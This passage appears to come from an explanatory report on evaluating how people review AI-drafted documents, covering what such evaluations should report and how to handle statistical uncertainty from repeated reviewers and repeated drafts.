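The experiment is direct evidence about one model on one task, which is useful to a company that uses a similar model to review AI drafts. It doesn't measure how people behave, and the minutes it counts are figures stated in a prompt, not time that anyone spent. People might ignore a stated error rate or skip checks because they are tired. Researchers could test how people respond by giving human reviewers the same drafts, telling a random half that the error rate is 3% and the rest that it is 30%, and recording what they look up.

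### What an evaluation should report

Other researchers can recalculate a combined figure, or replace a doubtful part of it, only if they have the numbers behind it. An evaluation should report at least the following:

| What to report | Example for the invented office |
|---|---|
| Counts and denominators for each step | 100 wrong drafts, 60 accepted, 45 acted on; 900 correct drafts, 45 rejected |
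| Source of the errors and how common they are | Natural errors, in 10% of drafts |
| Who reviewed the outputs | Number of reviewers, their training and experience, and whether they were people |
| AI model and date | Exact version, settings and month of use |
| Follow-up | 90 days from the action, with 18 errors still unfound |
| Uncertainty | A range that allows for repeated people and repeated drafts |

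The share of wrong outputs matters because people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. Readers also need to know whether the errors were planted. Lijo planned to compare planted errors with natural ones, but the drafting model made no natural errors in 140 briefs. Its true error rate could still be as high as about 2%.

Reviewers' expertise can change the result, as it did for the early-stage and advanced radiology residents. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 reliance studies they examined used lay people or crowd workers, and about half of the studies acknowledged this as a limitation. Seven simulated the AI's advice instead of using a working system, so their "model" entry in the table should describe how the researchers created the advice.

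Researchers can easily underestimate uncertainty because the same people usually judge many outputs and many people judge the same ones. Suppose 40 reviewers each judge the same ten wrong drafts, and they accept the draft in 240 of the 400 judgments, or 60%. If the judgments were independent, the 95% range would be about 55% to 65%. But if reviewers accept five of the drafts 85% of the time and the other five 35% of the time, the result depends heavily on which ten drafts the researchers chose, and the 95% range for the average acceptance rate across similar drafts is about 41% to 79%. Adding more reviewers would barely narrow that range, so the researchers would need more drafts.

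Differences between items can be a larger problem than differences between people in real data too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged used-car prices in 3,840 trials, and the results varied considerably from car to car but hardly at all from person to person. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people revise their answers after seeing a language model's, describes a standard solution, which is a statistical model with one term for each participant and another for each question. These terms account for repeated answers from the same participant and to the same question.

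Having few reviewers causes a similar problem. Lijo simulated experiments in which 16 workers did 15 tasks each and AI helped some workers more than others. Ranges that treated the tasks as independent contained the true value only 88% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. A method that left out one worker at a time and recalculated the result reached 95%.
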